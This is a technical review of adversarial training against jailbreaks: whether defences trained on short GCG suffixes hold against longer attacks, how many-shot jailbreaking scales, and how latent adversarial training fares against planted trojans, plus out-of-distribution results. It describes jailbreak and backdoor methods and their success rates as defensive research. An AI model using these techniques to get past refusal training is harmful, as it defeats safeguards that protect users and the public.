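The theorem uses the linear transformer and regression task that Fu and Wang later adapted to embedding-space training. The model infers hidden weights w from N worked examples with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, then predicts the answer for x_q. The attacker takes M more correct examples from the same distribution, shifts each xᵢ by up to ε without changing its yᵢ, and appends them to the original N. The shifted vectors no longer match their answers, which misleads the model about w.

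Adversarial training searches for the most damaging shifts in a suffix of fixed length M_train and adjusts the model to predict well despite them. Fu and colleagues study how large the error can be when a later attacker uses a suffix of length M_test. The exact worst-case loss is hard to analyse because linear attention multiplies the prompt by itself, so the shifts also multiply each other. They therefore expand the product into a clean part and three parts that contain shifts, bound each part separately, and minimise the sum of these bounds, a surrogate loss that is never lower than the true one.

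With suitable starting weights and unlimited training, the model converges to a simple rule. It averages yᵢxᵢ over the whole prompt, suffix included, multiplies the average by a matrix A, and takes the dot product with x_q. The matrix is

A = (ΓΛ + ε²ψI)⁻¹Λ

Γ = ((N + M + 1)/(N + M))·Λ + (tr Λ/(N + M))·I

ψ = M²·tr Λ/(N + M)²

where M is the training length M_train, Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, tr Λ is the sum of its diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix. With ε = 0, this is the solution that ordinary training finds.

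The formula is easier to read if the inputs have d independent coordinates with variance 1. Write s for the suffix's share of the examples, M/(N + M). On a clean prompt, the model then predicts approximately

w·x_q / (1 + (d + 1)/(N + M) + ε²·d·s²)

The last term in the denominator comes from adversarial training. It shrinks every prediction, and more so when the training suffix takes up a larger share of the prompt. With d = 20, N = 100 and ε² = 20, training without a suffix gives predictions about 83 per cent of the right value. Adversarial training lowers this to 47 per cent with a suffix of 5 examples and 8 per cent with a suffix of 20.

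### Where the square root comes from

Call the shrinking factor c. A longer test suffix moves the average of yᵢxᵢ further, roughly in proportion to its share s_test, and the model then multiplies this movement by c. The squared error from the attack therefore grows as c²·s_test². When the adversarial term dominates the denominator, c is proportional to 1/s_train², so the squared error is proportional to s_test²/s_train⁴. For suffixes that are short compared with the prompt, s is close to M/N, which gives the last term of Fu and colleagues' bound:

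error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N²·M_test²/M_train⁴)

The training length is raised to a higher power than the test length because the shrinking factor depends on the square of the suffix's share and appears twice in the squared error. The length term equals N² times the fourth power of √M_test/M_train, so it stays constant if this ratio does.

For example, training on 20-token attacks and defending against 120-token ones gives √120/20, or about 0.55. The ratio is the same when training at 5 tokens and defending at about 7.5, training at 10 and defending at 30, or training at 40 and defending at 480. By this rule, making the training attacks four times as long covers attacks sixteen times as long.

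### What the bound assumes and guarantees

Fu and colleagues assume that both suffixes are at most on the order of the original prompt's length, and they use a budget ε of order √d, about the norm of a typical example vector. An attacker can therefore replace much of an example's content, which the small budgets of most embedding-space training would not allow. The large budget represents the attacker's freedom to choose whole tokens. In a one-hot code, where each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, swapping one token for another moves the vector by √2.

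The large budget also produces the square root. If ε were small, the adversarial term would hardly affect the denominator, c would stay close to its ordinary value, and the length of the training suffix would make little difference.

The bound is too loose to show that the trained model is useful. Before it is simplified to orders of magnitude, it contains a constant term of 2·tr Λ. A model that outputs zero for every prompt has an expected error of ½·tr Λ under the same measure, whatever the attacker does. The bound is therefore at least four times as large as that model's error. The theorem does predict how vulnerability should change with the two lengths, which the experiments can test.

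### Experiments on chat models

Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. They used GCG to find suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens and trained the models to refuse. Each update combined 8 attacked requests with 56 ordinary instructions. They then attacked every model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of ten replies was harmful.

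Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30 per cent in every setting, including attacks with 120 tokens. The table shows the effect of training length on a larger model, Vicuna-13B. It gives GCG's success rate in per cent for each length of the attacker's suffix.

| Training suffix | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
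| 5 tokens | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| 20 tokens | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

After 5-token training, protection faded steadily as the attacks grew longer. After 20-token training, longer attacks worked no better than short ones.

Training takes longer with longer suffixes, but the time grows more slowly than the suffix length. Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with suffixes of 5 tokens, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens, and 20.4 hours with 50 tokens. Using 20 tokens instead of 50 cuts training time by about a third.

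The training adjusted only the matrices that produce queries and keys, so the extra robustness must come from changes in which tokens the models attend to. Fu and colleagues measured success rates rather than attention weights, so it is unclear whether attention became sharper or more even.

### How well the square-root rule fits

For each of the five models, the GCG success rate rose with √M_test/M_train, with a correlation above 0.7 over 48 combinations of training and attack length. The fit was much less consistent for attacks not used in training. Among these, BEAST builds suffixes by beam search, GCQ searches by querying the model, and AmpleGCG uses a trained suffix generator. The AutoDAN in this table is a suffix attack by Zhu and colleagues, unrelated to the genetic algorithm of the same name.

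| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GCQ | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

Some of the low correlations are harmless, because training reduced the success of AmpleGCG and AutoDAN to nearly zero in most cases and left little variation to explain. BEAST is a more serious exception. On Mistral, 120-token BEAST attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time after 20-token training and 22 per cent after 30-token training, the opposite of what the rule predicts. When Fu and colleagues trained with BEAST instead, the correlation was strong for both BEAST and GCG attacks (for GCG, 0.91 on Vicuna and 0.88 on Qwen). The choice of training attack may therefore matter as much as its length.

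High correlations are also weak evidence for the square root itself. Across the 16 success rates for the two trained versions of Vicuna-13B, the correlation is 0.97 with √M_test/M_train, 0.90 with the plain ratio M_test/M_train, and 0.78 with a measure that uses only the training length. The square root fits these figures best, but a correlation above 0.7 could arise simply because longer training suffixes give better protection at every attack length.

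The rule also stopped describing the effect of attack length once the training suffixes were long enough. For the version of Vicuna-13B trained at 20 tokens, the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.55 across its row, but the success rate falls from 12 to 7 per cent. The useful finding is that moderately short training suffixes can be enough, though the exact exponent is much less certain.

### A longer attack on the same task

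The result covers attacks that get longer while the task stays the same size. In the regression theorem, the right answer is w·x_q however many examples the attacker appends, just as refusal remains the right response to a harmful request however long the suffix is. A model can succeed at any suffix length by learning to ignore the suffix, but that would not help it add longer numbers.

Disregarding a suffix still counts as generalisation, because the trained models kept working when attacks had more tokens and occupied positions that were not attacked in training. It most resembles tasks where the extra tokens are irrelevant, such as finding one fact in a long text. The match is imperfect, since a model searching for a fact has to read the whole text before it can tell which parts to ignore.

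Protection also depended on the kind of attack. PAIR rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix. Its success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84 per cent to 53 after 5-token training and 42 after 20-token training, but was 55 after 50-token training, so longer training suffixes gave no lasting benefit. They did help against DeepInception, a role-play prompt written by hand, whose success rate fell from 76 per cent to 39 after 5-token training and to zero after 20-token training.

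Fu and colleagues measured the models' usefulness by comparing their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Training lowered the models' win rates, but they still won at least about half of the comparisons. The test contains few harmless requests that sound harmful, so it would largely miss the over-refusal that other researchers found after embedding-space training.

### Looking for the same effect in embedding space

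Zhang and colleagues cite this result as evidence for continuous adversarial training, the embedding-space method used by CAT and CAPO. But Fu and colleagues trained their chat models on real text and state that they analyse only discrete adversarial prompts. Their theorem is closer to embedding-space training than their experiments are, because the attacker in the theorem shifts vectors continuously.

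No published experiment appears to repeat the comparison of lengths with embedding-space training. The closest work is *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT, shifting the embeddings of the request's tokens and adding no suffix, then tested them with four kinds of suffix attack. On Mistral, training cut GCG's success rate from 74.6 to 7.4 per cent and BEAST's from 65.8 to 5.0 per cent. Training without extra tokens therefore protected the model against attacks that add them. But every suffix in these tests had 20 tokens, so we can't tell from these results whether the protection weakens as suffixes get longer.

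Fu and Wang's bound contains the attack length M in the factor 1 + Mρ²/N², where ρ is the attacker's budget for each example, but the proof seems to lose a factor of M. The shifts to all M examples can move the prediction in the same direction, so their combined effect grows with M and the squared error with M². The factor should then be 1 + M²ρ²/N², which agrees with the M_test² in the earlier theorem. With N = 100 and ρ = 1, the published factor is 1.0005 for 5 attacked examples and only 1.01 for 100, which would make length almost irrelevant. The factor with M² reaches 2 when the attacker shifts all 100 examples.

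Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) provide a partial replication in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on in-context regression with 40 examples. Their attack uses gradient steps to change a few examples until the model outputs a chosen wrong number. It changes the model's input vectors continuously, much like an embedding-space attack, but the changes don't have to be small.

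Training against attacks on 3 examples made the models much more robust to attacks on 7 examples. Fine-tuning an already trained model worked about as well as adversarial training from the start. Accuracy on clean prompts fell very slightly when the attacker changed the vectors xᵢ, and moderately when the attacker changed the answers yᵢ.

These experiments suggest that protection against a few corrupted vectors can extend to more of them, even when the attacks are continuous. They don't test longer inputs, because the prompt always had 40 examples. Anwar and colleagues also trained against only two attack sizes, 1 and 3, which is too few to check a square-root rule.

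### Many-shot jailbreaking

The evidence from attacks that use much longer contexts is less favourable to defenders. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues put a harmful request after a long invented dialogue in which an assistant repeatedly answers questions that the model would normally refuse. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 such exchanges and worked consistently with 256. On one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

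The attack's strength follows a power law in the number of examples n:

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets the starting difficulty, α sets how quickly more examples help the attacker, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. Larger models had higher values of α, so attacking them took fewer examples. In-context learning from harmless examples follows similar curves, so Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack uses the same ability. If it does, the vulnerability would be hard to remove without damaging in-context learning.

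Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the attack harder to start but did not reduce α. If K is zero and C doubles, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples for the same effect, or four times as many when α = 0.5. An attacker with a large context window can supply that many. Training models to respond harmlessly to examples of this attack also did not prevent harmful replies at long enough context lengths.

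The linear model behind the square-root rule does not predict this. In that model, the damage depends on the square of the suffix's share of the prompt, (M/(N + M))². It reaches a quarter of its maximum when the suffix is as long as the prompt and 81 per cent when it is nine times as long, so further length adds little. One likely reason for the difference is that the theorem's attacker cannot change the answers in the suffix, whereas a many-shot attacker writes them too. Each additional example is then more evidence that the assistant is supposed to comply.

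Anil and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack by adding a GCG suffix to each example in the dialogue. The suffix made a harmful reply far more likely when there were no examples, but had a much smaller effect in long dialogues. They suspect that the effectiveness of such suffixes depends on their position in the text. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating suffixes for each length they tested.

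Sheshadri and colleagues' hidden-layer training reduced the success rate of a many-shot attack with GCG on Llama-3 to zero. But they did not report how the success rate varied with the number of examples, so it is unclear whether their training changes α or only C. Changing the prompt before the model reads it may be a more promising defence. Schaeffer, a co-author of the many-shot study, reports that doing so lowered the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent in one case, while fine-tuning only increased the number of examples the attack needed.

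### How many tokens the attacker controls

An attacker's power may depend more on the number of tokens under their control than on the total length of the input. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the internal activations of a few input tokens to make a model write an exact continuation. The longest continuation he could dictate grew in proportion to the number of attacked tokens:

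t_max = κ·a

where a is the number of attacked tokens and κ depends on the model. Attacking a single token's activations could dictate up to about 100 output tokens, and attacking more could dictate as many as 1,000.

Fort also compared the amount of information the attacker controls with the amount in the output. Controlling one bit of output took between 16 and 25 bits of input, across models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a hundred. The ratio was similar for attacks through ordinary tokens, which carry far less information than activations do. If input and output tokens come from the same vocabulary, an attacker would need 16 to 25 text tokens to control each output token. A 120-token suffix could then fix about 5 to 7 tokens exactly, enough for the opening words of a compliant reply. Fort attacked existing models, so these results don't show whether adversarial training would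 change κ.

Anwar and colleagues varied both context length and the number of attacked examples. Longer contexts made their transformers more robust when the attacker controlled a fixed number of examples, but robustness was about the same at every length when the attacker controlled a fixed proportion.

The linear model explains both findings. If the attacker can shift k of n examples by a limited amount, the average over the examples moves by an amount proportional to k/n. Going from 40 examples to 80 therefore halves the attacker's influence if k stays at 3, but leaves it unchanged if k is always a tenth of the examples.

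A longer input does not fully protect a model unless the size of each change is limited. Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can force a linear transformer to make almost any prediction by changing a single example. The change must be larger when there are more examples, because each of the n examples contributes only 1/n of the average, but an attacker with no limit can always make it large enough.

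These comparisons concern how vulnerable a model is to attack at each context length, and Anwar and colleagues trained a separate set of transformers for each length they tested. A model trained only on short contexts might not benefit from a longer context if its attention failed to spread correctly over the additional examples.

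## Results under other kinds of distribution shift

Test data can differ from training data in ways besides length. Reviews may come from another website, photographs may be blurry, and attackers may use methods the model wasn't trained against. Adversarial training has helped most when the new inputs are noisy or slightly altered versions of the kind of data the model was trained on. On new kinds of text, its gains are usually a point or two, and under some shifts it makes performance worse.

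### From one kind of text to another

The fullest case for a benefit comes from Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*. They build on the link between adversarial training and training on nearby distributions. Suppose a model's loss changes by at most η on average when an adversary moves each training input by up to 2r. They prove that the worst loss over all distributions within r of the training distribution then differs from the measured training loss by at most

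η + M·√( [(2d)^(2D/r² + 1)·log 2 + 2·log(1/θ)] / n )

with probability at least 1 − θ. Here M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of coordinates in an input, D is the largest distance between two inputs, and n is the number of training examples. A more robust model has a smaller η, so the bound favours robustness.

The second term makes the bound useless in practice. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and r = 8/255, the term drops below M only when n has more than 20 million digits. Yi and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't apply to distributions far from the training data, such as cartoons when the model was trained on photographs.

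Their experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned BERT-base with PGD on its word embeddings and tested it on text from other sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first two tasks. The third task is judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, and its scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Adversarial, Euclidean budget | Adversarial, L∞ budget |
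|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | short film reviews (SST-2) | full-length reviews (IMDb) | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Sentiment | full-length reviews | short reviews | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Inference (MNLI) | telephone calls | letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Inference (MNLI) | telephone calls | face-to-face talk | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Similarity | image captions | video captions | 89.5 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
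| Similarity | video captions | image captions | 84.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Similarity | headlines | news sentences | 62.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Similarity | news sentences | headlines | 75.6 | 75.3 | 76.1 |

The first row is a test on longer inputs, since IMDb reviews average about 230 words and the short reviews about 19. Adversarial training improved the score by up to 1.4 points. But it helped about as much when the model was trained on long reviews and tested on short ones, so the gain probably has little to do with length. BERT was also pretrained on long passages, and most parts of a long review express the same sentiment, so a longer review doesn't require extra steps of reasoning the way a longer sum does.

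The inference results are the clearest evidence of a benefit. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points on letters and face-to-face talk, but stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary model's 83.0 on telephone calls, the training source, so the gains don't simply reflect a better model overall.

The similarity results are mixed, and Yi and colleagues interpret them too generously. They look at the gap between scores on the training source and the new source. After training on video captions, this gap narrowed from 14.4 to 13.8 points with the Euclidean budget, which they count in favour of adversarial training. But the gap narrowed only because the score on video captions fell further than the score on image captions, the new source. They also give only one figure per test and do not compare adversarial training with random noise, which produced part of the accuracy gain in some earlier classifier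 studies.

Pretraining may provide some of the same stability. Yi and colleagues attacked the embeddings of three networks that had not been fine-tuned. The last layer's output changed most in a randomly initialised copy of BERT, less in BERT itself, and least in RoBERTa, which had more pretraining. They suggest this explains why RoBERTa performs better on new data. However, RoBERTa was also trained on more text, which alone could improve both its stability and its performance on new data.

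### A harder benchmark for text

Moving between IMDb and SST is a mild shift. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the average sentence embeddings of sentiment datasets and found this pair among the most similar. They built a benchmark called BOSS from more distant pairs. Each of its five tasks has one large training set and three test sets from other sources, which they chose partly because an ordinary model did badly on them. For example, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 per cent on other Amazon reviews but 47.4 per cent on DynaSent, a collection of sentences chosen or written to be hard for classifiers.

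They then compared plain fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness, including FreeLB. The table shows how many points the score changed when FreeLB replaced plain fine-tuning.

| Task | Change on the training source | Changes on the three other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews +0.5 | DynaSent +0.6, tweets −2.0, film reviews +1.5 |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments −1.5 | AdvCivil +6.1, Implicit Hate −1.6, ToxiGen −0.9 |
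| Inference | MNLI +0.4 | ANLI −0.1, contracts +3.9, WANLI +0.3 |
| Finding names | Wikipedia +0.2 | news −2.4, legal text +2.8, social media +2.3 |
| Answering questions | SQuAD +0.4 | AdversarialQA −0.1, NewsQA +1.3, SearchQA +2.1 |

FreeLB helped on 9 of the 15 shifted test sets, with an average gain of 0.9 points. This was the best record of the five methods, but Yuan and colleagues conclude that none improves significantly on plain fine-tuning. On DynaSent, FreeLB recovered about half a point of a 44-point drop. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.5 per cent on the same test without any examples, although they caution that some of the test data may have been in large models' pretraining data.

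FreeLB's largest gain was on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by running automatic text attacks on Civil Comments, the training source. FreeLB made almost no difference on ANLI and AdversarialQA, for which people wrote new examples that fooled a model. This fits the idea that training on small embedding perturbations helps with altered copies of familiar text but does little for difficult new text.

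Even FreeLB's gain on AdvCivil may have come partly from fitting the training source, Civil Comments, less well. FreeLB lowered accuracy on Civil Comments by 1.5 points, and among the models that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way, those with higher accuracy on Civil Comments tended to have lower accuracy on AdvCivil. Perhaps the models that did better on Civil Comments relied more on cues that the attacks remove.

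The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the baseline figures appear to contain errors. The toxicity scores for plain fine-tuning are identical to those for EDA, a method based on random word edits, and differ from the plain fine-tuning scores elsewhere in the paper. With those other scores, FreeLB gains 12.9 points on AdvCivil and helps on 10 of the 15 test sets. For sentiment, the plain fine-tuning scores match those of T5-large, although the methods were supposedly compared on T5-base. If the baseline was T5-large, the comparison understates FreeLB's contribution.

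### Noise, blur and contrast

The largest gains under shift come from corrupted images. Yi and colleagues trained a ResNet34 image classifier on CIFAR-10's small photographs and tested it on copies corrupted in one of 15 ways, each at its strongest setting. Adversarial training with an L∞ budget raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 57.8 to 73.8 per cent and lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images from 94.8 to 93.5. With random pixel noise, accuracy rose from 34.8 to 80.2 per cent. But with fog it fell from 67.0 to 41.0, and with reduced contrast from 36.8 to 16.1.

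On the larger ImageNet photographs, adversarial training improved accuracy under every corruption, and with a Euclidean perturbation budget it raised the average from 15.0 to 36.3 per cent. The true gain may be smaller, because the ordinary classifier looks suspiciously weak in this comparison. Changes in brightness alone reduced its accuracy from 74 to 34 per cent.

In a linear model with score w·x, strong random noise can have the same effect as a small worst-case shift. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d pixel values has a length of about σ√d, but most of it is perpendicular to w, so it typically changes the score by only about σ‖w‖, as much as a worst-case shift of length σ. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, so training against a short worst-case shift also prepares the linear model for random noise about 55 times as long.

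Lower contrast is different because it weakens the evidence for the right answer. If an object is 0.3 brighter than its background, cutting the contrast to a tenth leaves a difference of 0.03. That is about 8/255, a common perturbation budget for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so the model may have learned to ignore differences of this size. Yi and colleagues offer a related explanation, that fog and contrast changes rescale the adversarial perturbation. They also found that accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell as they increased the perturbation budget in training, so more local robustness isn't always better.

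### New photographs of the same things

Corruptions are artificial, and a model may meet quite different changes in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including newly collected photographs. Among models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly. They therefore asked whether a training method beats this trend, and defined

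effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the standard test

A model can have higher shifted accuracy than its standard accuracy predicts, yet lower shifted accuracy than the model it replaces. Taori and colleagues call the first difference effective robustness and the second relative robustness. For example, adversarial training might lower standard accuracy from 76 to 60 per cent and shifted accuracy from 64 to 50. If ordinary models with 60 per cent standard accuracy usually get 47 per cent on the shifted test, effective robustness is +3 points and relative robustness is −14. Few of the 204 models were positive on both measures.

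Resistance to PGD attacks on pixels did not predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected to match the original test set. The correlation between effective robustness under attack and on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. For artificial corruptions it was 0.24, which is also weak.

Adversarial training looked better on video, where each model had to classify the worst of 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. Their relative robustness was still negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 architecture, because adversarial training had already lowered their accuracy so much.

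Adversarial training may help even when a shift is too large for Yi and colleagues' theory. They give ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, as an example of such a shift. A model that combined PGD training with layers for removing noise had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7. A painting changes most pixels but often keeps an object's outline, and adversarial training may push a model towards features like outlines. Since this model also had a modified architecture, the training may not account for all of the improvement.

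Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. One classifier trained on 300 million images did no better on new photographs than its accuracy on the standard test set predicted.

### Retraining on a new task

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion than Taori and colleagues did in the same month. They adapted ImageNet models trained with and without adversarial training to 12 other datasets, such as aircraft, flowers and food. In one version they trained only a new linear classifier on the fixed network's final features, and in the other they retrained the whole network.

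With fixed features, the robust models had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets. The gain was 21.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on CIFAR-10, but under 0.3 on three of the others. Retraining the whole network shrank the average advantage from about 5 points to 0.75.

The two studies measure different things. Taori and colleagues gave their classifiers no examples from the new source, so any accuracy lost during adversarial training lowered their scores. Salman and colleagues retrained on labelled examples of the new task, which can correct a poor classifier if its underlying features are good. In one architecture, strong adversarial training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 61.0 to 41.0 per cent, but after retraining on CIFAR-10, the robust model scored 96.0 per cent and the ordinary one 95.6.

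Salman and colleagues could also choose ε to suit each new dataset, which someone with no data from the new source can't do. The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. They suspect that the right value depends on how fine the relevant details are. If two classes differ only in one pixel, by less than ε, a model trained to ignore changes that small can't separate them. The curves relating accuracy to ε became much more alike when they shrank every dataset's images to the same low resolution and enlarged them again, which supports this explanation.

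Length generalisation is closer to the test that Taori and colleagues used, because the model gets no further training before it is evaluated on longer inputs. The transfer results suggest a different experiment, in which researchers adversarially train a model on short problems and then measure how many long examples it needs to perform well on long problems.

### Bird recordings and shifts shared by a whole source

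More recently, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training helped under a large natural shift in sound. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, they trained models on recordings that target individual birds and tested them on continuous recordings of whole soundscapes, where several species often call at once. The two sets of recordings also differ in microphones, background noise and habitats.

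One audio classification study compared two attacks on the spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. The first raises the classification loss, and the second changes the network's internal embedding of the recording as much as possible. The second still perturbs the input, so it isn't an embedding-space attack in the sense used for language models. Compared with ordinary training, training against the first attack improved average precision on unaltered test recordings by up to 10.5 per cent, and training against the second by up to 7.9 per cent. These gains are relative, so a 10.5 per cent gain would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.44.

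The ordinary models received the same standard data augmentation, which makes the comparison stronger. But the adversarial method also perturbed the model's weights during training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the inputs. This kind of training may suit part of the distribution shift, since a new microphone or steady wind makes many small changes across the spectrogram, but overlapping birdsong is harder to describe as a small perturbation.

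Changing the structure of the perturbation can make it more like a real distribution shift. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) reports that the usual method, which finds a separate perturbation for each image, generalises poorly when the changes are large. The paper's two alternatives use low-rank perturbations that depend on the image's domain, or source. For example, a camera with a blue tint alters all its photographs in a similar way, but perturbations found separately for each image need not share a pattern. The structured versions did better on DomainBed, a set of image tests in which models are trained on some domains and tested on another.

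### Planted triggers and attacks left out of training

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* tests whether perturbing a hidden layer during training can fix failures so rare that developers see no examples of them before release. The researchers planted trojans, which are hidden responses to particular triggers, by adding poisoned examples to the training data. They then trained further on clean data, using either ordinary adversarial training on the input (or, for text, on the embeddings), adversarial training on a hidden layer, or random noise of the same size in that layer.

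Each run produced a trade-off between clean performance and robustness, so the researchers compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. For ImageNet classification, they tested the models against 18 kinds of attack absent from training and two kinds of trojan. Compared with input-level training, hidden-layer training increased the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68 per cent for the new attacks, 68 per cent for trojans triggered by a small patch, and 1.5 per cent for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image. Most checkpoints from input-level adversarial training, which used standard PGD, were less robust to the new attacks than the model had been before that training.

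The advantage of hidden-layer training nearly disappeared on text classification, where DeBERTa-v3-large had to detect descriptions of people being injured. It beat embedding-space training by 1.1 per cent on human-written adversarial texts and by 1.0 per cent on trojans. The trojans here were eight mislabelled passages, each repeated 250 times in the training data, so removing them meant making the model forget memorised labels.

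Results for text generation depended on the dataset. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of good and bad replies plus eight keyword trojans, then continued training it on good replies only. Hidden-layer training removed the trojans better than embedding-space training with one dataset of replies and worse with another, although the trojans were the same. In some runs, all three methods made the trojans more entrenched. A developer who didn't know about a trojan couldn't detect this from the model's performance on clean inputs.

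The method also needs more tuning than is practical for its purpose, which is to protect against unforeseen failures. Results depend on which layer is attacked, and the researchers chose layers by looking for high clean and robust performance. If that search used the same failures as the final test, it relied on information a developer wouldn't have. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* did not test jailbreaks, which later work on targeted hidden-layer attacks examined.

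### New wordings for chat models

Hu and colleagues explain that embedding-space training misses rewordings, such as requests in the past tense, because it mainly repairs weaknesses peculiar to one model. They distinguish prompts that exploit such weaknesses from prompts that would naturally precede a harmful reply. Optimised GCG suffixes are of the first kind and seldom work on other models. In the team's tests of attacks made for Llama-3-8B on five other models, natural prompts written by a diffusion model succeeded far more often than GCG suffixes did.

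Their theorem relies on how well the generated prompts cover the real ones, rather than on closeness. Let M be the largest possible size of the robust loss, and let the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most τ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The average robust losses on generated and real prompts then differ by at most 2Mτ. If 30 per cent of real harmful requests use the past tense and the generator never does, τ is at least 0.3, so the bound is at least 0.6M. Reducing τ requires new prompts, because small embedding shifts around the generated ones leave it unchanged.

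*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark, OODRobustBench, on which models became significantly less robust to attack under distribution shift. Models that were more robust on familiar data were also more robust on new data, and the relationship was nearly linear. Local robustness can therefore carry over to inputs from another source, even when it does little for accuracy there.

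### Two opposing verdicts

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, present adversarial training as a way to improve out-of-distribution generalisation. They reason that it makes decision boundaries smoother and so less sensitive to changes in the input. Their evidence for language models is FreeLB, which they say improves generalisation in most scenarios. On BOSS, FreeLB does improve generalisation in 9 of 15 cases, but the average gain is under one point. FreeLB's original experiments mainly measured clean accuracy on standard benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about performance on new sources of data.

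The survey's evidence for models that handle both images and text is weaker still. It cites a study in which adding noise and blur to images reduced performance. The study shows that the models are fragile, but not whether training on such images would fix the problem. Yang and colleagues later write more cautiously that adversarial training and similar methods succeed to varying degrees in different domains.

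The opposite view is that nearly all claims of this kind, including claims that robustness to small perturbations would make AI systems safer, were wrong. One argument for it is that protection against one attack rarely extends to others. The ImageNet experiments with held-out attacks support this, as does the near-zero correlation on ImageNetV2. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) likewise points to a gap between adversarial robustness and realistic tests on new data. A more speculative argument is that training keeps creating new adversarial examples while it removes old ones. Testing that would require estimating how many adversarial examples a model has before and after training, which these studies don't do.

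The sceptical view of the general claim fits the evidence better, but training on small perturbations can still help outside the perturbation budget. The gains on noisy images are too large to dismiss, and those on letters and face-to-face conversation are modest but came with almost no change in performance on the training source.

Noise, blur, neighbouring video frames and automatic word swaps leave most of a familiar input intact, so they resemble small perturbations. Tweets and new photographs are separate inputs rather than altered versions of old product reviews or photographs, so training around the old inputs may never come near them. The failures on low-contrast images and the success on paintings show that distance from the old inputs is only a rough guide to whether adversarial training helps. It also matters whether the shift preserves the features that adversarial training favours.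 A longer sum preserves every digit's embedding exactly, but changes the number of digits and the positions of the relevant ones.
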